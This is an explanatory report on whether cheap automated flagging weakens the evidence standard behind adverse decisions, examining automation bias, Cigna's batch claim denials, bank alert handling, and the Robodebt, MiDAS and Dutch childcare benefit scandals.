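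Dana's agency doesn't know how many of its 95,000 unflagged claims are overpaid. It also doesn't know how often correct claims contain a wage mismatch like hers, unless someone checks a sample of them. *The Plausible and the Possible* (Ball, 2018) shows why these gaps matter. Suppose 99% of people carrying a concealed gun have a visible bulge, but so do 10% of people without one. If one person in a hundred carries a gun, only 9.1% of the bulges are guns. An officer who knows only the 99% figure could badly overestimate how strong the evidence is.

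The agency could check a random sample of unflagged claims, but it would need a large one. In the original example, the software missed 400 overpaid claims, and a sample of 1,000 would include only about four of them.

Selection also affects comparisons among people who do appear in the records. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) reports that average use of force was 2.3 percentage points higher in police encounters with minority civilians than with white ones. If officers didn't discriminate in whom they stopped, even a small bias in whom they encountered could explain that difference. Officers may still have discriminated, since discrimination in stops could also have hidden some of the discrimination in their use of force.

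Appeals produce outcomes only for the people who appeal. Dana might not know that she can, or she might decide that $900 isn't worth the trouble. Suppose 100 notices are wrong one year and 300 the next, but only ten of the recipients appeal and win each year. The number of reversals stays the same, although the agency made three times as many mistakes. The success rate of appeals can mislead too. If only people who have a payslip appeal, almost all of them may win, no matter how many notices were wrong.

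### What an auditor would need

The most direct evidence is how often the agency was right in the weakest cases it acted on, before and after the software arrived. For the same type of action in both periods, an auditor would need:

- each file as it stood when the investigator decided, without evidence that came in later;
- a record of which checks the investigator made and how long they took;
- the number of people screened, flagged, reviewed and acted on;
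- verified outcomes for a random sample of the actions with the least evidence behind them, whether or not anyone appealed;
- verified outcomes for a random sample of closed files and unflagged people.

People would have to grade the files to find the weakest, because the older ones have no machine score and a score leaves out whatever the investigator found. The graders may disagree a lot. Bambauer describes a study by Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich in which 224 judges considered whether the evidence in a hypothetical case justified a search. The judges' estimates of the chance that the search would succeed averaged about 55%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Several people should therefore grade each file, without knowing which period it comes from.

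If the agency assigns files to investigators at random, an auditor may be able to avoid grading. Suppose a strict investigator acts on ten files out of 100 and is right in nine, while a lenient one acts on 20 out of 100 and is right in 14. If the lenient investigator would act on everything the strict one does, five of the ten extra cases are correct, a hit rate of 50%. Repeating the calculation for each period would show whether the marginal cases had become weaker. Gaebler and Goel credit Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) with a statistically compelling method of this kind, though it requires data on individual decision-makers.

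The earlier period may also contain too few cases. When the agency sent 200 notices a year, the weakest 5% came to ten. If eight of those ten were right, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so a rate of 60% after the agency adopted the software wouldn't show that the standard had dropped. The auditor could combine several earlier years, or look for a programme that began with a trial, such as the British child benefit checks described in "How do checks change between a trial and a rollout?"

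## What happens to human review when flags multiply?

Suppose Dana's claim reaches an investigator who sends the notice without seeing the payslip. This could happen in at least four ways, and each would need a different remedy.

- She has too little time. She can give each file ten minutes, and the employer doesn't pick up the phone.
- She defers to the machine. She has time to call, but a score of 74 persuades her that she needn't. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
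- She has a numerical target. Her manager counts closed files, and a notice closes this one today.
- The agency has recorded a lead as evidence. An old flag on Dana's file reads "suspected overpayment", and the investigator counts it as a second reason to doubt her, although nobody ever checked it.

Experiments mostly test deference, and they provide evidence that it occurs, though this evidence is less clear for experts doing their own jobs. The evidence for the other three comes mainly from documents and interviews about insurers and banks.

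### Near-identical edits on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer moderators can undo, or revert, any edit. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studies a tool that helps moderators on 23 language editions decide which edits to look at. A machine-learning model scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging, and the tool puts a coloured mark beside edits that score above certain cutoffs. Edits just above and just below a cutoff are practically the same except for the mark, so if reverts jump at the cutoff, the mark is the likely cause. The study makes this comparison, called regression discontinuity, using edits from January 2019 to March 2020 that scored within 0.03 of a cutoff.

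| Mark | Chance of a revert just below the cutoff | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| "Likely damaging" | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| "Very likely damaging" | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

The figures are model estimates for English Wikipedia, and the jumps are similar elsewhere. The last row is less reliable because some editions run bots that automatically revert edits at that cutoff.

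At the lowest cutoff, marking an edit tripled the chance that moderators reverted it. This alone doesn't show that they accepted weaker evidence, because they can't read everything and may have missed bad edits that weren't marked. But they may also have relied on the mark to decide doubtful cases.

The share of reverts that a third editor later undid is a rough way to distinguish attention from deference. If moderators had been deferring to wrong flags, this share should have risen. Among unregistered editors it fell slightly, from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" cutoff and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the highest one. It did not clearly change at the lowest cutoff, where the flags are least accurate. This is only weak evidence for attention over deference, since the third editor may be using the same tool and seeing the same flag.

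Marking edits had a mixed effect on fairness. Moderators tend to be suspicious of people who edit without an account. Near the "likely damaging" cutoff, they reverted 33.5% of unmarked edits by unregistered editors and 15.5% of those by registered ones. For marked edits, the rates were 50.2% and 44.5%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to about six, mainly because moderators became less lenient with registered editors. But among registered editors, the lowest mark hurt those without a profile page, who are often newcomers, much more than the rest. The share of their edits that was reverted rose from 5.6% to 18.1%, compared with a rise from 4% to 7.4% for editors with a page.

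TeBlunthuis and colleagues also tried to measure whether moderators' decisions changed overall after Wikipedia introduced the scoring model, but revert rates fluctuated too much over time. Their study therefore shows how a flag affects the handling of a single edit, but not whether moderation as a whole became stricter or more careless.

### Mammograms with computer prompts

In screening mammography, a radiologist reads every image whether or not software has marked it, so researchers can study the effect of a flag separately from the effect of a longer queue. American regulators approved computer-aided detection, an older kind of pattern-recognition software, for mammography in 1998. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led a study, published in 2007, of 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2002.

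| Per 1,000 screening mammograms at those seven | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for further tests | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The share of recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis within a year fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. The patients and radiologists were much the same in both periods. The drop is consistent with radiologists using a lower standard for recalls, although the prompts may also have created more borderline cases.

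Fenton's team may have missed a real benefit, because the seven facilities screened only 156 women with cancer after they installed the software. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a study led by the researcher Gromet, which found that a single radiologist caught more cancers with the software and recalled only slightly more women. In an English trial with 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, one reader with the software found almost as many cancers as two readers without it, but recalled slightly more women. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review, reports conflicting results on detection. The rise in recalls is more consistent across studies.

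A smaller experiment suggests that radiologists dismissed most of the software's false marks but still recalled more women. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had originally passed as normal, including 31 from women whose cancer was found before their next screening. The software marked the cancer in 16 of those 31, but it also marked 73 of the 89 normal cases. With the marks, the radiologists recalled 42.1% of the cancer cases, up from 32.2% without them, and 23.9% of the normal cases, up from 16.9%. All 19 recalled more women overall.

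Whether the extra cancers found justified the extra recalls depends on how common cancer is among the women screened. About a quarter of the women in the experiment had cancer. If only five in 1,000 had it, as in ordinary screening, the same changes would mean roughly 140 extra recalls of healthy women for each extra cancer found. These results are old, and the Swedish trial under "When has cheaper flagging kept or raised the standard?" tests much newer software.

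### When do people defer?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

The finding about effort is more useful for Dana's agency. If an investigator can send a notice with one click but must write a paragraph to close a file, the agency has made it harder to disagree with the software than to agree. This could weaken review even if she has plenty of time and doesn't particularly trust the score.

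Experts may be better at resisting automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. All four negative studies tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the positive ones paid online workers to make judgements they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that found some bias among experts doing realistic tasks found much less of it. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

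The same overview describes people moving away from machine advice. Stevenson (2018) found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool when it was new, then drifted back towards their old habits. They may have distrusted the tool or stopped paying attention to it. Either way, a trial in the first few months would have overstated its lasting influence.

Studies also differ in what they count as automation bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures it by how often participants agreed with the AI. But agreeing with good advice isn't a mistake. If 90% of an agency's flags are right, a careful investigator will confirm about 90% of them, but so will one who confirms nine in ten without reading them. The better test is how often an investigator confirms flags that are wrong.

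### What happens when true cases become rare?

Cheap flagging often fills a queue with weaker cases, so a smaller share of the files reviewers see are true cases. This might change what they count as a true case. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to pick out blue dots from a series ranging from purple to blue. When blue dots became scarce, people began to call purple dots blue. The same thing happened when threatening faces and unethical research proposals became scarce. An investigator who reacted this way would start to see ordinary discrepancies as overpayments, lowering her standard without noticing.

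Research on rare targets more often finds the reverse. When targets are rare, people usually miss more of them, raise fewer false alarms, and stop searching sooner, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images. Missed targets are the main worry in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of true targets well below 1%. A reviewer who followed this pattern would wrongly clear cases instead of wrongly confirming them.

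*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, an experiment in which experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells, notes that the direction of the shift can depend on whether people learn after each decision if they were right. Levari's participants got no such feedback. Investigators who seldom hear which of their notices were wrong get little, so the same widening could happen to them.

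Judging the color of dots is still very different from reviewing a benefit claim. How blue a dot looks is a matter of degree, and the viewer has nothing else to check, but a reviewer can settle Dana's case by looking at her payslip, whatever else is in the queue. The finding probably applies best to loose categories, such as "suspicious" payments, and hardly at all to questions a reviewer can answer from a document.

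### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed. The system behind the denials, PXDX, does not use AI in the modern sense. It flags claims that don't match a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for each illness. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to do 50.

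One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor. His own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid.

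Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It declined to answer detailed questions. The Hospitalist describes a later California lawsuit in which two Cigna plan members accused the company of failing to give claims the thorough and fair review that state rules require.

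If the former employees are right, cheap flags clearly led Cigna to act on less evidence, and not through drift or overwork. Traditionally, a nurse and then a doctor had to review a claim before Cigna could deny it, which could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the list, said that Cigna had found it cheaper just to pay small claims. The list made it cheap to deny them. In 2014, Cigna staff considered adding to the list a nerve test that the company had been covering without review. They estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, although it acknowledged in a company presentation that doing so would "create a negative customer experience".

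So Cigna's managers chose to let a mismatch replace a doctor's reading of the file, and a former official said the legal department approved the idea. The company also had little reason to fear its mistakes, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Muney defends the list as merely identifying claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse. This could be true of many of them, since a mismatch may be good evidence against covering some tests.

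We can also learn little from the 1.2 seconds about how people review under time pressure, because nobody can read a medical file that fast. Even the 20-second reviews reported in Gaza, covered in "Did AI target generation lower the standard for strikes?", gave reviewers more time to check.

Cigna's reviews outside PXDX are better evidence of how targets affect reviewers. Its medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases, and the company also timed decisions for which doctors opened files. In a ProPublica article (2024), Debby Day, a Cigna doctor, described the pressure as "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers". The article reports that company dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Day recalled medical directors telling her that they couldn't do the job well in that time.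 The target created the shortage of time, so hiring more doctors might not have helped if Cigna had kept it.

### What banks do with their alerts

American banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more to the government if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves crime. Software produces most of the leads. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, found that the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so staff dismissed or merged the great majority of alerts. Among banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports led to one.

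The number of reports has since grown from 4.3 million in the 2022 financial year to 4.8 million in 2025, according to the *Year in Review for FY 2025* from FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects them. Banks file only some of these reports, and the rest come from casinos, money-transfer firms and others. The figures don't show whether the evidence behind each report got weaker, since crime and the number of transactions may also have grown.

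Few reports start a criminal case. In the 2025 financial year, 11.7% of new criminal investigations at the IRS, the US tax authority, began with a filing from a financial institution, and nearly nine in ten of those investigations began with a suspicious activity report. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that these reports started around 275 investigations, assuming the IRS opened about as many cases as in earlier years. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000. American auditors found that police looked at about 5.4% of these filings between 2014 and 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

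Investigators get more use out of the reports once they have a suspect. FinCEN notes that 88.6% of new IRS criminal cases had at least one filing on the main subject, and that officials searched its data 63.9 million times in the year. A report that nobody follows up isn't necessarily a mistake, because the law requires only a reason to suspect. It does the customer little harm as long as it stays a lead in a database.

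The harm comes when the bank acts on its own suspicion. *Why banks are suddenly closing down customer accounts* (New York Times, 2023) examined more than 500 account closures. Staff review the software's alerts every day, and several reports on one customer often lead to closure. People found out when their cards stopped working, and some waited weeks for their money. The banks do not track how often they close accounts wrongly, so nobody can calculate the share of closures that were correct. JPMorgan Chase said it closes accounts "only after appropriate review and consideration of the facts", and that the vast majority of closures are correct.

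Bryan Delaney, who owns bars in New York, lost his accounts at Chase. His staff rounded cash deposits down to the nearest thousand and kept the rest for change. To the bank, this looked like structuring, the crime of splitting up cash to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Delaney replied that he had filled out the $10,000 forms many times and had nothing to gain by avoiding them. His deposits fit both explanations, so the pattern alone couldn't show which was right.

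### How a suspicion becomes a reason

Some banks close accounts by rule. In *AML and UDAAP*, Reimann (2022), a former chief compliance officer at Citibank, gives the example of automatic closure after two suspicious activity reports. Such a rule treats a lead as evidence, because the bank no longer asks whether either suspicion was correct.

The two reports may not be independent. Since 2000, government guidance has suggested that banks report continuing activity again at regular intervals, and the current timetable puts the second report about four months after the first. A bank could therefore report a bar twice for the same innocent habit of rounding down its deposits. Suppose that one customer in 1,000 launders money, and that a launderer is ten times as likely as an honest customer to trigger a report. After one report, the probability of laundering is about 1%. A second, independent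 report would raise it to about 9%, but if the second report only repeats the first, the probability stays at about 1%.

Reimann describes how this might happen to Tom, an invented character who has been with his bank for 25 years. A news story about his step-brother's fraud conviction triggers an alert. A reviewer finds that Tom once lent the step-brother money, and the bank marks Tom as "high risk" and sends him a letter closing his account. Each step relies on the one before, and nobody asks Tom about the loan.

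Banks have reasons to behave like this. A wrongly closed account loses them a customer, while a missed launderer can bring a large fine, and FinCEN alone imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 financial year. European banks face similar incentives. In AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*, the industry insider Mariola Marzouk says that bank investigators "choose to err on the safe side" because they don't want the blame if a customer later turns out to be a criminal. A Spanish bank in the same investigation first denied using AI to close accounts, then said that it used algorithms but that a person always had the final say. A reviewer with the incentives Marzouk describes could close an account even after a careful review, so it is hard to tell deference to the algorithm from self-protection.

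### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have begun to make it easier to dismiss an alert. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four banking regulators stated that deposits near $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a report. They also said that banks needn't run a separate review of a customer after each report, or document a decision not to file one. This guidance clarifies existing law without changing it, but it may affect practice. Mondaq, a legal news site, quotes a Treasury official acknowledging the industry's complaint that regulators had expected an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" for decisions not to file. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that staff will clear fewer customers if clearing them takes more paperwork. The drawback of requiring less paperwork is that auditors will find fewer records of why staff dismissed an alert.

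Another change makes it more practical for banks to check a flag by asking the customer. Banks are not allowed to tell customers about a suspicious activity report, and fear of breaking this rule can stop them from asking any questions. In September 2026, regulators clarified in a joint statement that banks may discuss the underlying facts as long as they don't reveal the report (Sanneh, 2026, *Agencies clarify banks may contact customers tied to SARs*). So before closing a bar owner's account, a bank could ask him why his deposits are always round numbers.

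Regulators have also proposed to penalise banks mainly for "significant or systemic" failures, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). Banks would then be less likely to be penalised for missing a single launderer, so they would have less reason to close accounts on thin suspicion, though they might also miss more launderers. The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

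AI agents that can investigate alerts and draft reports may push the volume up again. Richards, a financial-crime expert interviewed by Thomson Reuters, expects more reports, but "not necessarily better" ones. The agents could also gather facts that clear a customer, but a bank that fears fines more than complaints has less reason to use them for that.

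## What happened when data matches became welfare debts?

Public agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used software to find people who might have been overpaid benefits, then demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of them, many of whom owed nothing. None of the three systems needed advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared two databases and divided one number by another. Michigan's MiDAS followed fixed rules, and the Dutch tax authority scored claims with a statistical risk model that is modest by today's standards. All three cases seem consistent with the worry that easy flagging lowers the standard for action. But officials may instead have chosen a lower standard first and then used software to apply it.

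### Australia before Robodebt

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the benefit agency Centrelink, was comparing benefit records with tax records long before Robodebt. According to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, this kind of matching began in 2004 and found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk and investigated only about 20,000 of the riskiest, because investigating the rest would have cost too much.

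The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces an overview of these investigations by a later Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient, in case there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer made the employer supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after that.

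For about a decade, Australia could generate flags easily, and the department still checked before it acted. It left its surplus flags unopened, as Dana's agency could have done with its 4,500. This counts against the idea that having too many flags is enough by itself to weaken the standard for action.

From 2010–11 the department could store its matches, including those nobody had reviewed, and by 2015 it had 866,857 possible overpayments on record for just three financial years. That must have looked like a lot of uncollected money to anyone seeking budget savings. The commission thought this was a mistake, because a discrepancy doesn't always mean an overpayment and the 20,000 files that staff already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money.

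### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Employers gave the tax office only a total for a period, which could be the whole financial year. Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method known as income averaging.

Suppose Mia, a casual warehouse worker, gets shifts in ten of the year's 26 fortnights and earns A$1,300 in each. She claims no benefit in those fortnights. In the other 16 she has no work, correctly reports earning nothing, and receives A$500 a fortnight. Suppose also that the rules let her earn A$100 a fortnight freely and take away 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. (Mia and these benefit rules are invented.)

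Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which averages out at A$500 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | Ten with work | Sixteen without work |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$1,300 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$300 |

Every report Mia made was correct, and she owes nothing. But averaging makes it appear that she was overpaid A$200 in each of 16 fortnights. The department demands A$3,200 and may add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to A$3,520.

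Responding online might not have protected Mia. The department showed recipients the employer's name and the amount, and asked them to confirm or correct it. Mia would probably have confirmed the A$13,000, because she did earn it. The Royal Commission found that people who did this had no warning that the department would then average the figure over the employment dates the employer had reported.

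Averaging gives the right answer when someone earns the same amount every fortnight, but very few recipients did. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a Conversation article by the academic who analysed benefit records for the commission, reports how many recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. The share ranged from under 3% for youth payments to between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. One recipient, Deanna Amato, worked full-time for half the financial year and then claimed a student payment for the other half, but the department spread her wages over the whole year.

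DHS had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it analysed averaged debts and found that just over 95% differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The department therefore couldn't rely on averaging to work out how much anyone owed. This doesn't mean that 95% of these people owed nothing, since some of the differences may have been small, and Glenn notes that averaging worked in some recipients' favour.

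### What replaced the investigation

| | Before | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a year | About 20,000 | About 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| Who looked into the discrepancy | A compliance officer | In most cases, the recipient, online |
| Who obtained the pay records | DHS, from the employer if necessary | The recipient |
| What happened if the recipient gave no explanation | DHS could require records from the employer | The system averaged the tax figure and raised a debt |

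The full system started in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notifications a week, as many as the department used to investigate in a year. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilot first. This failing also matters in the British and New Zealand cases under "How do checks change between a trial and a rollout?"

This burden shift was unusually harsh. The department could ask about wages from five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. The department still had legal powers to get the records from employers, but it had stopped using them. It also left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online.

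Many people never responded. The department wrote to former recipients at addresses it had held for years, or through online accounts they may have stopped checking. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch. The department could therefore expect most debts to rest on averaging. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people, had an averaged debt.

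Glenn was more favourable to the scheme. About 20% of cases ended without a debt once the recipient had made contact. He pointed out that manual reviews had produced a similar share, so critics were wrong to call it an error rate. But this figure doesn't cover people who never made contact, whose debts nobody had checked. It also doesn't count people who owed something but less than the department demanded.

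He also concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" at the time. But the department largely controlled what was available, and it had stopped asking employers for the records that would have settled the matter. The evidence therefore fails Nance's test of reasonable completeness, just as a notice sent without Dana's payslip does.

The effective standard for raising a debt fell under Robodebt, and an auditor could see this without estimating hit rates. Before Robodebt, the department generally based debts on an employer's records or the recipient's own account. Afterwards, its weakest debts were based on a yearly income total and the lack of a reply.

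### Who lowered the standard?

Officials in DHS proposed averaging as a deliberate change in practice, with no change to the written law, because they were under pressure to get through more cases. The Attorney-General's Department's summary describes a compliance branch whose managers wanted more volume, in a government that saw welfare as a reliable source of savings. The 2015 budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. It could hardly have saved that much if an officer had to ring employers about each case.

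In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, was told in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, officials had drafted a proposal that Cabinet went on to approve. It didn't mention averaging, and it stated that no legislation was needed and that the method of calculating overpayments wouldn't change, which was false.

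In one sense, the ministers lowered the standard without deciding to, since most of them had no way of knowing what they were approving. But the Royal Commission found that some of the officials who wrote the proposal knew it would mislead Cabinet.

The order of events also suggests that software didn't cause officials to lower the standard. Glenn records that staff began applying the new approach by hand in July 2015, a year before the online system, and handled 100,000 discrepancies this way. Automation then let officials apply the lower standard to far more people.

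Low-effort data matching still played a part. Without hundreds of thousands of stored discrepancies, the government could not have promised A$1.7 billion, and if each debt had still needed an investigator, most of those discrepancies would never have been pursued. The fairest account seems to be that matching created the temptation, automation made it practical to act on, and officials chose to do so.

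### Why did it take until 2019 to stop?

By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and there were reports of suicide. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but ministers defended it. DSS obtained a new in-house opinion that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort", though the opinion cited no statute or case. Glenn's report, published that April, did not question whether averaging was legal, and ministers later cited the report against their critics.

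Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal caught the error and set aside a number of debts because averaging alone couldn't prove them. DHS could have tested the point at a higher level by appealing, but it corrected the individual cases and otherwise carried on as before. The tribunal didn't publish its first-tier decisions, so other recipients couldn't easily find out about them. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it.

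Two Federal Court cases in 2019, one of them Amato's, ended the scheme. They led the department to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November, the government stopped raising debts based on averaged tax data alone.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment by Beach (2026), gives the fullest count and calls the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's figures are close to these, with A$746 million refunded. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, from a former minister, gives almost the same sum but 526,000 people. The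 sources must be counting different groups of people, and the court's figure is safer because it is tied to a legal definition of the debts.

Besides refunds, the government paid A$112 million under a settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, including evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Those eligible include people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a false debt had materially contributed to that death.

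The promised savings never arrived either. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries. In terms of the earlier model, officials acted as though s, their share of the harm from a wrongful debt, was close to zero. The government eventually bore much of that harm, but only years after the people who made the decision had taken credit for the promised savings.

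Several bodies have since examined individual responsibility. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a legal framework for automated decisions (see "What can lawmakers, agencies and AI suppliers do?"). A public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times (SBS, *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*).

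The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* covers six people referred by the Royal Commission. The anti-corruption commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled DSS officers while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

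The inquiries differ over Morrison. The Royal Commission concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew of the earlier legal warning and never asked why it had disappeared. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the anti-corruption body cleared him because he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. These findings are compatible, since a minister can fail in his duty without being corrupt. But if a minister may rely on his officials, and the officials have removed the warning, it is hard to see who was supposed to notice that the standard had changed.

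### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan went further than Australia, because its system accused people of fraud as well as claiming they had been overpaid. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The background was a financial crisis, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had criticised it for missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties.

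MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. It could also spread someone's earnings over a whole quarter, as Robodebt spread them over a year, so a person who worked in January and claimed in March might appear to have hidden income. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. If the claimant didn't answer, or gave an answer the rules treated as inadequate, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. It took some of this money from wages and tax refunds.

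Fraud requires that someone misreported on purpose. A mismatch between two records is very little evidence of that, and a lack of response from an abandoned account is none. The agency had cut about a third of its staff around the time it brought in MiDAS, so it had fewer people to check the findings just as software was producing more of them.

The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. Some of those people may still have been overpaid by mistake, but that carries no fraud penalty. A wider review found that 85% of 40,195 automatic findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part.

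These reviews explain why published totals differ. The 93% figure covers the first batch, while Carr's figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused covers all of 2013 to 2015. The percentages in the wider review imply about 44,000 wrong findings. Carr also cites a newspaper estimate of up to 50,000 from January 2017, before that review was complete.

Having a person involved may explain part of the gap between 85% and 44%, but staff could also have received different kinds of cases. And 44% is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The staff worked in the same agency, probably with much the same thin evidence, so adding a person wasn't enough to make the process sound.

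There is no comparable error rate from before MiDAS, so a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the standard fell. The system's design is better evidence. Someone at the agency or its contractors decided to count an unexplained mismatch as proof of intent, and programmed MiDAS accordingly. When claimants challenged the findings, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them. That looks much more like a chosen standard than like overworked reviewers rushing their checks, although the staff cuts removed people who might have caught the mistakes.

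The state refunded money it had taken, and in January 2024 a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people. By then, some people the state had accused using MiDAS had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

### Full repayment in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and could reclaim it later. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on earlier cases, to score applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the country's data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The officials didn't see why an application had scored highly, so the score gave them a reason to suspect the parent but no particular fact to check.

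Even so, the model only selected people for review. The rule that officials applied next ruined families. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and the authority held that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share was entitled to nothing for that year. If a mother received €10,000 and her records were €200 short, she would have to repay the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. In some investigations, officials also stopped payments to all the clients of a suspected childminding agency without first looking at each family's case.

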